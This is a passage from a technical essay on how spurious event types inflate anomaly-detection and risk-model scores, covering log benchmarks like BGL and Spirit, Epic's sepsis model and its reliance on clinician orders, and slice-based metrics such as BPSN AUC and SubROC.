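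In the first five million lines of Thunderbird and of Spirit, over 99% of anomalous lines had a template with a score of exactly 1. In the Thunderbird sample, 226,071 of the 226,287 anomalous lines shared the same template. A detector that flagged only this template would have an F1 of 0.9995, although it would miss every other kind of anomaly.

Spirit is nearly as uniform. Two messages about the same disk device, a status error and a warning that the drive was not ready for a command, account for 99.4% of its anomalous lines. Each occurs 380,271 times, so the machine probably wrote them together. Hundreds of thousands of positive lines may therefore come from a small number of failing disks, and testing on them gives little evidence of how a model would handle other failures.

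In BGL, which is more varied, about 80% of anomalous lines have a template that never occurs in a normal line. The audit's rule still found 99.95% of the anomalous lines, probably because its training sample was small. Suppose an event type occurs in thousands of anomalous lines and ten normal ones. A random 1% of the normal lines has a 90% chance of missing all ten, and the rule then flags the type and finds all those anomalies. With a 10% sample, that chance falls to 35%. More normal training data can therefore make the rule miss more anomalies. The two studies used different parsers, so sample size can't account for the difference exactly.

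The context also predicts the label in BGL. At every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the context score identified more than 91% of anomalous lines, compared with 2% to 13% in Thunderbird. Repeated alerts could produce this result, because an anomalous line would often follow others of the same type. A sequence model might therefore score well on BGL by using either the neighbouring alerts or the line's own template, and its score would not distinguish between the two.

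Wittkopp and colleagues also compared five detectors and found that the two neural networks outperformed the three older methods, especially on contextual anomalies. Their comparison did not include a rule as simple as the audit's, so it does not show how much of the networks' advantage a list of event types could match.

### What the baselines can establish

If a list of event types gives an F1 of 0.993 on BGL, a neural network with a similar score may have learned only event types. Or it may have learned much more, but the benchmark contains too few cases where that would change the score. The same limit applies when a trivial rule does well on traces of failed AI agents.

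A low score from one simple baseline is weak evidence that detection requires a model of event order. On HDFS, the unseen-type rule had an F1 of 0.527, but counts of the same event types, which also ignore order, reached 0.956.

None of these baselines can show that an event type is spurious, because AUC and F1, like the ranker's weights, depend only on how often each event occurs with each label. In the invented security queue, flagging the burst of failed logins gives a higher AUC than flagging the new connection (0.900 against 0.875) but a lower F1 (0.643 against 0.711).

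In line-labelled data, the event type may be what the label records. An expert who reads "drive not ready for command" and marks the line as anomalous has labelled the message itself. About two-thirds of the lines in the full Spirit log are labelled anomalous, so the label can hardly mean that a line is unusual. Nyyssölä and colleagues question whether such common messages should count as anomalies. For a ranker that has to find these messages, the event type is the right feature to use, not a shortcut.

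If the operator wants to find failing disks, the label is only a proxy. The message is still a good guide to failure if failing disks produce it, but it could also be a spurious cue. For example, a maintenance script that runs only on old machines might trigger the message on healthy and failing disks alike. Because old disks fail more often, the message would predict failure until someone installed the script on every machine. We can't tell from Spirit's labels which explanation is right.

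### Labels that come from outside the message

To separate them, researchers need a record of the failure that doesn't depend on the log, such as repair records or the time they deliberately caused a fault. They also need bias-conflicting cases, meaning failed disks that never wrote the message and healthy disks that did. Line-labelled data exclude silent failures, because experts can't label a line that was never written. The data should also cover different conditions, including machines with and without the script. If the message accompanies failures only where the script runs, it is probably spurious.

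Some existing data sets meet part of this standard. *ClusterLog* (2023) uses logs from Lustre, a file system for large computers, into which researchers injected faults. The time of each injection is known, but experts labelled the later lines by their relevance to the fault, so the messages still influenced the labels. *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems* (Wittkopp, 2024) starts from rough failure times supplied by monitoring systems and trains a model to identify which lines around those times are abnormal. Only the failure times, not the labels on individual lines, are independent evidence. The dissertation also treats finding root causes and finding anomalies as separate tasks, and reports a ranking method that places 90–98% of root-cause lines among its first ten candidates.

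In LO2Token, a data set that Nyyssölä and colleagues built from the logs of a microservice system, each log is labelled according to the test that produced it, so nobody has to judge the messages. Each run includes 53 tests designed to cause errors and one designed to succeed. The successful tests ran for longer, and a model could have recognised them by the length of their logs, so the researchers shortened those logs by a factor of almost 13.

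The Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Log Data Set V1.1* (2020) contains six days of logs from four simulated web servers, each attacked twice on the fifth day. The attack times are known independently of the messages, but anything else unique to the fifth day would also predict an attack. The data also contain only eight attacks, however many log lines those attacks produced.

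## Sepsis alerts and the events that record a clinician's suspicion

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics improve survival, so many hospitals use models that score each patient's risk and alert staff when the score is high. Hospital records share a weakness with line-labelled logs, in that some of a model's input events also help determine which patients count as positives. But the records give the time of each event, so researchers can check how well a model ranks patients before a given event occurs.

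The best-documented sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

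### Why orders predict sepsis

Epic's model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. To evaluate the ranking, researchers usually calculate the AUC from each patient's highest score up to some cut-off time, such as the onset of sepsis.

A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders antibiotics, blood cultures to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which can rise when tissues are short of oxygen. Like the test orders in the Boston data, these orders predict the outcome without causing it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, staff had ordered cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous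 fluids before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

A high lactate result is a core feature, unlike the order for the test. But a model can't easily separate the two, because a patient has no result until somebody orders the test.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including charges from the first day but no test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. This accuracy suggests how much a sepsis model could gain from orders alone, though the study did not test sepsis prediction.

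### Inputs and training labels of the two versions

The first version is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says the model uses 50 variables, including medication orders. Kamran and colleagues confirm that antibiotics are an input.

The training labels also depended on clinicians' actions. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified septic patients from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis and could learn little about the cases they missed.

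Epic released the second version, an ensemble of decision trees, in 2022. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it has 66 features, chosen from 900 candidates. Epic adopted a consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, for the labels and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, according to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

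The second version of Epic's model reduces this reliance but may not remove it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, still list the administration of medication and procedures among its inputs, along with age, diagnoses, vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory values. Epic gives the full details only to its customers, so the published studies don't establish whether antibiotics still affect the score. The model's trees also handle most missing values without filling them in, so they could treat a patient with no result for a test differently from one with a normal result, and learn indirectly from whether the test was ordered.

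### Scoring patients before the first order

Kamran and colleagues tested the first version's dependence on orders by discarding every score that came after the first relevant order and recalculating the AUC. For example, suppose a ranker scores a patient 1 if the record contains an order and 0 otherwise, and that 85% of septic patients and 20% of the others have an order before the cut-off. The ranker's AUC is then (0.85 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.83. If the evaluation stops at each patient's first order, every patient scores 0 and the AUC falls to 0.5.

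The first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues used all scores up to discharge, many of which came after the patient was already septic. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47 when they used only scores from before the first order. At the hospital's alert threshold, 5% of the patients flagged before any order turned out to have sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients.

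The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when only scores from before the first blood culture were counted, but only to 0.61 when the cut-off was the first order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when their suspicion is strong. Only 29% of septic patients had an order for fluids, so that cut-off also removed fewer scores.

Part of the fall could come from having little data early in a stay. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first relevant order, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided patients into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before the first relevant order in every group, but the difference was smaller in groups with more data.

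They also trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If using earlier data lowers both models' AUC by the same amount, about three-fifths of the drop for Epic's model is not due to its use of orders. This estimate is rough because the two models use different inputs and nursing scores may themselves reflect concern about a patient.

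Septic patients whom nobody yet suspects may also be harder to identify. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scores patients on arrival from the triage nurse's notes, vital signs and basic details. It flagged 97.5% of the septic patients for whom staff ordered sepsis screening or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage, but only 76% of the other septic patients. The orders themselves can't explain the difference, because the model doesn't receive them. The symptoms that alarm a nurse probably also raise the score, though some nurses may write their suspicion into the notes.

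### How the length of a stay affects the AUC

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, which is odd for a model whose inputs include vital signs and laboratory results. One possible reason is that the evaluation ranks patients by their highest score, and patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high score.

If the scores were independent random numbers, a septic patient with n scores would have a higher maximum than another patient with m scores with probability

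n / (n + m).

In Michigan, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. Random scores over stays of these lengths would give an AUC of about 0.76. But the median septic patient met the criteria after 5 hours. If the septic patients' scores were cut off at that point and the others' at discharge, random scores would give an AUC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the effect is much smaller in practice. It would still raise the 0.87 and lower the 0.62 and the 0.47, and chance performance needn't be exactly 0.5 in any of these comparisons.

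The AUC also depends on how the evaluation treats patients without sepsis. In the invented example, if the evaluation cuts off only the septic patients' data at their first order, a fifth of the other patients keep a score of 1 and the AUC falls to 0.40 rather than 0.5. Kamran and colleagues tabulate order times only for septic patients and don't say whether they also cut off the other patients' data at an order.

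Tuttle and colleagues measured how much the choice of method affects results for the second version. They studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran but staff did not see its scores. For each septic patient they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for each other patient the highest score of the whole stay. The resulting patient-level AUC was 0.86. They argue that this method overstates the model's performance here, because it ignores septic patients' earlier false alarms and because most patients without sepsis went home within hours, leaving little time for a high score.

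As an alternative, they evaluated individual predictions. Every hour, starting with the second hour after admission, they compared each patient's highest score over the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated a hospital that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because a false alarm can suppress an alert the patient needs later.

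Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour horizon and reported a prediction-level AUC of 0.84 under Sepsis-3. They trained the model on their own hospitals' patients, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay. When an evaluation pools all hours instead, giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs, raises a model's AUC. Whichever of these two factors explains more of the difference, neither prediction-level AUC shows whether the model relies on orders.

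### Definitions of sepsis that contain the orders

Dutta and colleagues evaluated the second version with the cut-off at the first order, using three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction and suspected infection, and researchers using hospital records infer the suspicion from a culture and antibiotics. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which US health authorities use for surveillance, also combines cultures and antibiotics with organ dysfunction. SEP-1, a Medicare quality measure, dates onset from signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction.

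The data came from 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, and clinicians did not see the scores. The model's AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for ASE. Stopping at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics reduced the AUC slightly for SEP-1 but did not reduce it for Sepsis-3 or ASE.

The lack of a fall under Sepsis-3 is weaker evidence than it seems. Dutta and colleagues set Sepsis-3 onset at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so an evaluation that stops at onset has already excluded most of the scores that the test would remove. ASE has a similar problem because its onset can also depend on these orders. SEP-1 onset doesn't depend on them, so the SEP-1 result is more informative. It suggests that the model relied only slightly on cultures and antibiotics.

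Under Sepsis-3, stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUC much more, from 0.89 to 0.75. Lactate orders don't determine the onset of Sepsis-3, so stopping there removed more scores. This result is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that the model's performance before clinicians recognised sepsis did not degrade significantly under any definition.

However, the fall may not come from reliance on lactate orders. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This area tends to rise when positives become more common, because for a random ranking it equals the share of positives. It would normally have fallen if the model had only become worse at ranking the same patients.

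A change in the mix of patients could explain both movements. If the filter mainly kept patients who eventually had a lactate test, it would remove most people who came to the emergency department with minor problems. The remaining group would be sicker, with sepsis more common but harder to tell from other serious illness. The model's results by visit type are consistent with this. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and the AUC was 0.75, compared with 2.9% and 0.89 among all patients. Reliance on lactate orders may still account for part of the fall, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

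### The second version in four health systems

Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, again under Sepsis-3. Unlike Dutta and colleagues, they set onset at the time a patient met all the criteria, so an order could come well before onset. They then moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture.

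| Study | Model and hospital system | AUC up to onset | AUC before the first order |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kamran and colleagues | First version, Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Comparison model without orders, Michigan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate only) |
| Wong and colleagues | Second version, Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
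| Wong and colleagues | Second version, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Wong and colleagues | Second version, Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Wong and colleagues | Second version, MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In these four systems, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Stopping at the first lactate order alone reduced it by at most 0.02, compared with 0.14 at Mass General Brigham. The difference supports the patient-mix explanation, because Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off for septic patients and apparently kept the rest of the sample. But each health system had trained its own copy of the model, so the copies may also differ in how much they use lactate.

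A small fall in AUC could also mean that the cut-off hardly moved. In Michigan, correct alerts came a median of 7.3 hours before onset and 7.1 hours before the first order. In Oregon, the medians were 10.3 and 3.4 hours, and Oregon also had the largest fall in AUC. The test was therefore more demanding in Oregon, and the model still ranked patients well.

Michigan appears in both studies, but its figures of 0.47 and 0.80 can't be compared directly because the studies differed in more than the model version. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients and used a composite definition of sepsis, while Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, many of which ended within a day. Wong and colleagues also compared both versions on the same patients, which is better evidence. The first version's AUC up to onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the second's at every site, and it also did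 worse before the first order. The second version is therefore probably better, but Epic changed the inputs, labels, model type and training data together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of relying less on antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues point out two limits of their labels. A patient with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics counts as a negative, so the study can't show whether the model finds patients whom clinicians miss altogether. The alerts were also live, so an alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could then count toward labeling the patient positive. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which is evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rate may be distorted in the same way.

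Even a precise definition of sepsis onset can place it too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model can therefore predict that onset several hours ahead and still alert doctors after they would have started antibiotics.

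### Alerts that arrive too late

An alert needs to reach staff before they recognise the problem themselves. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's first version using 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Of these visits, 2,253 had both an alert and sepsis. Half of those alerts came after the onset of sepsis, and the median lead time was 0 minutes.

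This timing would fit a model whose score rises only after clinicians place orders, and Ostermayer and colleagues note that orders for antibiotics and cultures may influence the score. They did not compare scores from before and after the orders, so the timing doesn't test this directly. The alert also appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so it could have come late even if the score had risen earlier.

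A model that relies partly on orders may still speed up treatment. For example, a nurse's lactate order could raise the score, and the resulting alert could prompt a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose care team had access to Epic's warnings received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the first version of Epic's model did not reduce the time to antibiotics.

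## Disaggregated evaluation when the event type is recorded

The sepsis studies tested a model's dependence on orders by discarding the scores that came after them. Many records have no such clear cutoff but do show which cases contain the event, so developers can use disaggregated evaluation instead. They report the model's performance separately for each slice, a subset of the test data with a shared property. Here, one slice contains the cases with the salient event type and the other contains the rest. AUC compares pairs of cases, and the pairs with one case from each slice provide most of the evidence about a shortcut.

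### Four kinds of pairs

Each pair consists of a positive and a negative. The event can occur in both, only in the positive, only in the negative, or in neither, which sorts the pairs into four cells. Let p be the share of positives with the event and q the share of negatives with it. Then

AUC = pq·A(both) + p(1 − q)·A(positive only) + (1 − p)q·A(negative only) + (1 − p)(1 − q)·A(neither),

where each A is the AUC within that cell. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove this formula for any division of the cases into groups.

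In the security queue, 90% of incidents and 10% of other cases have the burst of failed logins. The learned ranker adds 4.39 to a case's score for the burst and 4.33 for the new outbound connection. When an incident and another case both have the burst, only the connection affects their order. The connection occurs in 80% of incidents and 5% of other cases, so only the incident has it in 76% of these pairs, and the two cases tie in another 23%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.875. The AUC is the same when neither case has the burst.

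If only one of the two cases has the burst, that case always ranks higher. When it is the incident, it scores at least 4.39 and the other case at most 4.33. The table compares this ranker with one that sorts by the connection and uses the burst only to break ties, and with one that ignores the burst.

| Which case has the burst | Share of pairs | Learned ranker | Connection first, then burst | Connection only |
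|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 9% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Only the incident | 81% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.875 |
| Only the other case | 1% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.875 |
| Neither | 9% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.9675 | 0.9670 | 0.875 |
| All pairs, with the burst in half of each class | | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The learned ranker misorders every pair in the third row, but that row contains only 1% of all pairs, so ordering them all correctly would raise the overall AUC by 0.01. The first two rankers differ in AUC by 0.0005 overall and by 0.76 in that row.

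In the last row, the burst occurs in 50% of cases in both classes, so each cell makes up a quarter of the pairs and the learned ranker's AUC falls to 0.69. The other two rankers score 0.875, because a burst that is equally common in both classes breaks ties at random. A smaller change also lowers the learned ranker's AUC. If a backup program adds bursts to harmless cases while 90% of incidents still have one, the AUC falls by 0.02 for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of harmless cases with a burst, and it drops below the connection-only ranker's AUC once that share exceeds 56%. These forecasts assume that the AUC within each cell stays the same, so the new burst cases must resemble the old ones in every other respect.

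### Why each slice looks sound on its own

A developer who calculated the AUC separately for the slices with and without the burst would get 0.875 for each, the same as for the ranker that ignores the burst. The burst adds the same amount to every score in its slice, so it can't change the order within that slice. The error only appears when cases from both slices are ranked together, as they are in a real queue.

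Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual probabilities, wouldn't reveal the problem either. All the cases that score 4.39 have the burst, and 17.4% of them are incidents. If the developer converted the scores into probabilities, those probabilities would be correct in both slices. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model that receives the slice as an input is always calibrated in each slice. A ranker can therefore be perfectly calibrated in each slice and still depend heavily on the event that separates them.

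Both slices have a lower AUC than the whole queue, which happens whenever the attribute that defines the slices helps the ranker, whether or not that attribute is spurious. If the developer splits the queue by the connection instead, the learned ranker has an AUC of 0.90 in each slice, which is also below the whole queue's 0.9675.

### Subgroup AUC and its cross-group versions

Researchers who study bias in text classifiers already use three of the four cells. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, examined models that score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness that could drive people out of a conversation. They compared comments that mention a given identity, the subgroup, with all the others, the background:

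- Subgroup AUC uses positives and negatives from the subgroup. In the queue, this is the cell where both cases have the burst (0.875).
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) corresponds to the cell where only the negative has the burst (0.00).
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) corresponds to the cell where only the positive has it (1.00).

In one simulation, the model scores every comment in the subgroup much too high. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC both stay at 1.0, while BPSN AUC falls to 0.76.

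They found the same pattern in a public toxicity model, which they tested on 77,000 simple artificial sentences, half of them toxic. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. The model could tell toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it. Of the 1.8 million real comments they collected, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. Because a word in a comment is much like an event in a case, this result applies to event types better than most results in the fairness literature, which concern groups of people.

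Borkan and colleagues warn that artificial sentences reveal only large errors tied to specific words. Scores on real comments were generally lower and varied more between identities. A later version of the model, trained with extra harmless comments that mention these identities, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for "homosexual" on the artificial sentences. It also improved on short real comments, but much less on real comments of all lengths.

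An event can raise scores without putting any pairs in the wrong order. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues define the average equality gap, which compares cases with the same label. For negatives, it is the probability that a negative with the event outscores one without it, minus one half. The gap is 0 if the event makes no difference and 0.5 if negatives with the event always score higher. It is 0.5 for the learned ranker in the queue and 0 for the connection-only ranker.

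Reporting a single number per slice can still hide the error. Pinned AUC, an earlier metric, is computed on the subgroup mixed with an equally large sample of all the data. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that this metric can overstate or understate bias when the share of positives differs between subgroups. On the burst slice, the learned ranker, which uses the shortcut, has a pinned AUC of 0.94, higher than the connection-only ranker's 0.875.

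Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group version xAUC and apply it to risk scores for criminal defendants. They trained a logistic regression on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, to rank people who did not reoffend above people who reoffended violently. The AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than among white defendants (0.701), but the cross-group comparisons put Black defendants at a disadvantage. The model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60.4% of the time, whereas it ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend above a Black defendant who reoffended violently 81.3% of the time. RankBoost, an algorithm designed for ranking, produced nearly the same gap (59.9% and 82.7%), so training on the order of pairs doesn't remove the problem.

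### Precision and recall at a fixed reading budget

AUC counts errors anywhere in the queue, but analysts read only the top. Suppose they open the first 1,500 cases. Under the learned ranker, these are all 765 cases with both events and 735 of the 1,035 with only the burst. If tied cases appear in random order, the expected results are as follows.

| First 1,500 cases | Learned ranker | Connection first, then burst | Connection only |
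|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents found | 848 | 843 | 806 |
| Precision | 56.5% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Recall, incidents with the burst | 94.2% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Recall, incidents without the burst | 0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |

The learned ranker finds about four more incidents than the ranker that puts the connection first, but it finds none of the 100 incidents without the burst of failed logins. Whether the extra four justify missing those 100 depends on the incidents. If attackers can avoid triggering failed logins, they can reliably escape the analysts' review when the learned ranker is used.

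If the burst becomes equally common in both classes, the learned ranker finds only 420 incidents in the first 1,500 cases, while the other two still find 806. Recall by slice shows this failure before the change happens, but overall recall at the budget shows it only afterward.

Precision by slice can lead a developer to the wrong correction. When the connection comes first, 75% of the opened cases with the burst are incidents, compared with 16.5% of those without it. Incidents are rare in the slice without the burst, making up 100 of 8,200 cases, so low precision there is a poor measure of how many the ranker misses. A developer who looks only at precision might wrongly conclude that the ranker puts too many cases without the burst near the top.

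Results also depend on the chosen budget. The first two rankers perform identically at budgets of 765 cases or fewer, where they select only cases with both events, and at 2,285, where they select every case with either event. Borkan and colleagues prefer threshold-free metrics for this reason. If a queue's budget changes between weekdays and weekends, a team could report recall by slice at several budgets next to the four cells.

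### SubROC

A log may have hundreds of event types, and the suspicious one may be a combination of two. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) introduced SubROC, a tool that searches all combinations of recorded attributes, up to a chosen length, for subgroups with an unusually low or high AUC. To find weak subgroups, it subtracts each subgroup's AUC from the overall AUC and can multiply the difference by two weights, one for the subgroup's size and one for how evenly it divides into positives and negatives.

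The weights matter because a search over thousands of small subgroups always finds some with a poor AUC by chance. Siegl and colleagues set a minimum subgroup size of 20 cases. Without weights, the five weakest subgroups in each of five data sets contained 22 to 29 cases on average, and only one of the 25 passed a significance test. The test compares a subgroup's AUC on separate data with that of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of subgroups tested. With the weights and some further filtering, the search found much larger subgroups that passed, except in the smallest data set, which had 690 cases. In another trial, they reversed the model's scores for a chosen subgroup of 54 cases, and the weighted search ranked it first.

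SubROC measures the AUC within a subgroup, so it can't directly detect wrongly ordered pairs across slices. In the security queue it would flag both slices, since each is 0.0925 below the overall AUC. It would do much the same if the developer split the queue by the connection. With the weight settings Siegl and colleagues used, the search also ranks the slice containing the missed incidents lower. That slice, which lacks the burst, scores about 9, while the burst slice, which is half incidents, scores about 167. A developer could adapt the tool by replacing the subgroup's AUC with BPSN AUC, though the shortcuts that make the search fast would need new proofs.

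### When the decisive cell holds ten positives

The cell where only the other case has the burst contains 90,000 pairs, but they come from just 100 incidents and 900 other cases. Pairs that share a case aren't independent. To estimate the uncertainty, we can calculate for each positive the share of negatives that it outranks, and for each negative the share of positives that outrank it. If V₊ and V₋ are the variances of these shares, the standard error of the AUC for m positives and n negatives is approximately

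√(V₊/m + V₋/n).

This is DeLong's method, the usual one for AUC, and Kallus and Zhou note that it also applies to pairs from different groups. For the connection-only ranker, V₊ is 0.04 and V₋ is about 0.012, so the standard error in this cell is 0.020. Treating the 90,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of less than 0.001.

If the team keeps only a tenth of the queue for testing, the cell contains ten incidents and 90 other cases. The standard error rises to 0.064, and the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.875 runs from 0.75 to 1.00. The number of incidents without the event limits the precision, so adding harmless cases would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, the standard error would be 0.063.

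Many teams instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples cases from the test set with replacement, recalculates the metric on each sample, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They should sample cases rather than pairs, or whole attacks if one attack produced several cases. Some samples may also contain no positives from a small cell. If the cell has only three positives in a test set of 1,000 cases, this happens in about 5% of samples.

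The bootstrap fails for the learned ranker because its AUC in the cell is 0.00 in every draw, so the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.00. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that such single-point intervals hide the uncertainty about cases the test set doesn't contain. They simulated test sets from the results of 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the task. They didn't study cross-slice cells, but ten positives are below even the lower end of that range. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that bootstrap intervals for small subgroups are often off-centre and too narrow, and recommends a Bayesian interval when any count is in single digits.

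With ten positives, a simple count is easier to interpret than an AUC. If analysts read the learned ranker's top 150 of the 1,000 test cases, they find none of the ten incidents without the burst. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact interval for proportions, puts the true recall between 0% and 31%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all recalls as equally likely has an upper end of 28%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests another method, which adds one or two imaginary successes and failures before the bootstrap. Recall is around 94% for incidents with the burst, so ten positives are enough to show that the ranker does much worse on incidents without it, but not enough to choose between two rankers whose recall is 70% and 80%.

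The team can also measure the error using only the harmless cases, with the average equality gap for negatives. The small test set has 90 harmless cases with the burst and 810 without. A gap close to 0.5 would show that the burst, or something that accompanies it, raises scores strongly, but it wouldn't show how many incidents the analysts miss as a result.

To measure that, the team needs more incidents without the burst. It can pool several months of data or label more cases from that slice. Random labelling is slow because only one case in 82 is an incident. Among cases with the connection, one in six is an incident, but labelling only those cases misses incidents without this core feature and makes the ranker look better than it is. The team should therefore label some cases with the connection and some without, and weight each by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

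Dividing the data more finely makes the shortage worse. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided 135,634 human comparisons of language-model answers by topic in *Who Defines "Best"?*. As they raised the number of topics from 100 to 600, the chance that two models' results overlapped grew almost in proportion. A team that suspects a particular event type will learn more from a single test of that type than from a table of every type in the log.

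### Gaps that do not come from a shortcut

A poor result in a cross-slice cell shows that scores differ between the slices, but not that the event is spurious. If the AUC of the ranker that uses only the connection is split by the connection instead of the burst, it is 0.00 in pairs where only the other case has the connection. The learned ranker's AUC is also 0.00 in pairs where only the other case has the burst. Any ranker that relies on a single event fails on the cases that break the pattern, even if the event is part of how the intruders work. As with the log benchmarks, counts of events and labels can't show whether the event is a core feature.

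A gap can also appear when the ranker doesn't use the event. Suppose the connection is more common in cases with a burst. It occurs in 90% of incidents with a burst and 60% of those without, and in 30% of harmless cases with a burst and none of those without. The connection-only ranker then has an AUC of 0.80 within each slice, 0.95 when only the incident has a burst, and 0.65 when only the harmless case has one. This gap arises because cases with a burst contain the core evidence more often, though it resembles a mild version of the shortcut pattern.

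Pfohl and colleagues argue that such differences are normal. Even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ, so neither equal nor unequal performance reliably shows whether a model is good. They propose a controlled comparison, in which the evaluator chooses a variable that might explain the gap, reweights the whole test set so that this variable has the same distribution as in the slice, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted set with its performance in the slice. If the two agree, the variable accounts for the gap. Controlling for the recorded features reliably accounts for the gap only if, among cases that match on those features, the outcome is equally common in every slice. This condition fails in the last example, where 75% of cases with both the connection and a burst are incidents, compared with all of those with the connection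 but no burst. After reweighting by the connection, the ranker's AUC is about 0.86 on the whole test set and 0.80 in the burst slice, even though the ranker never uses the burst.

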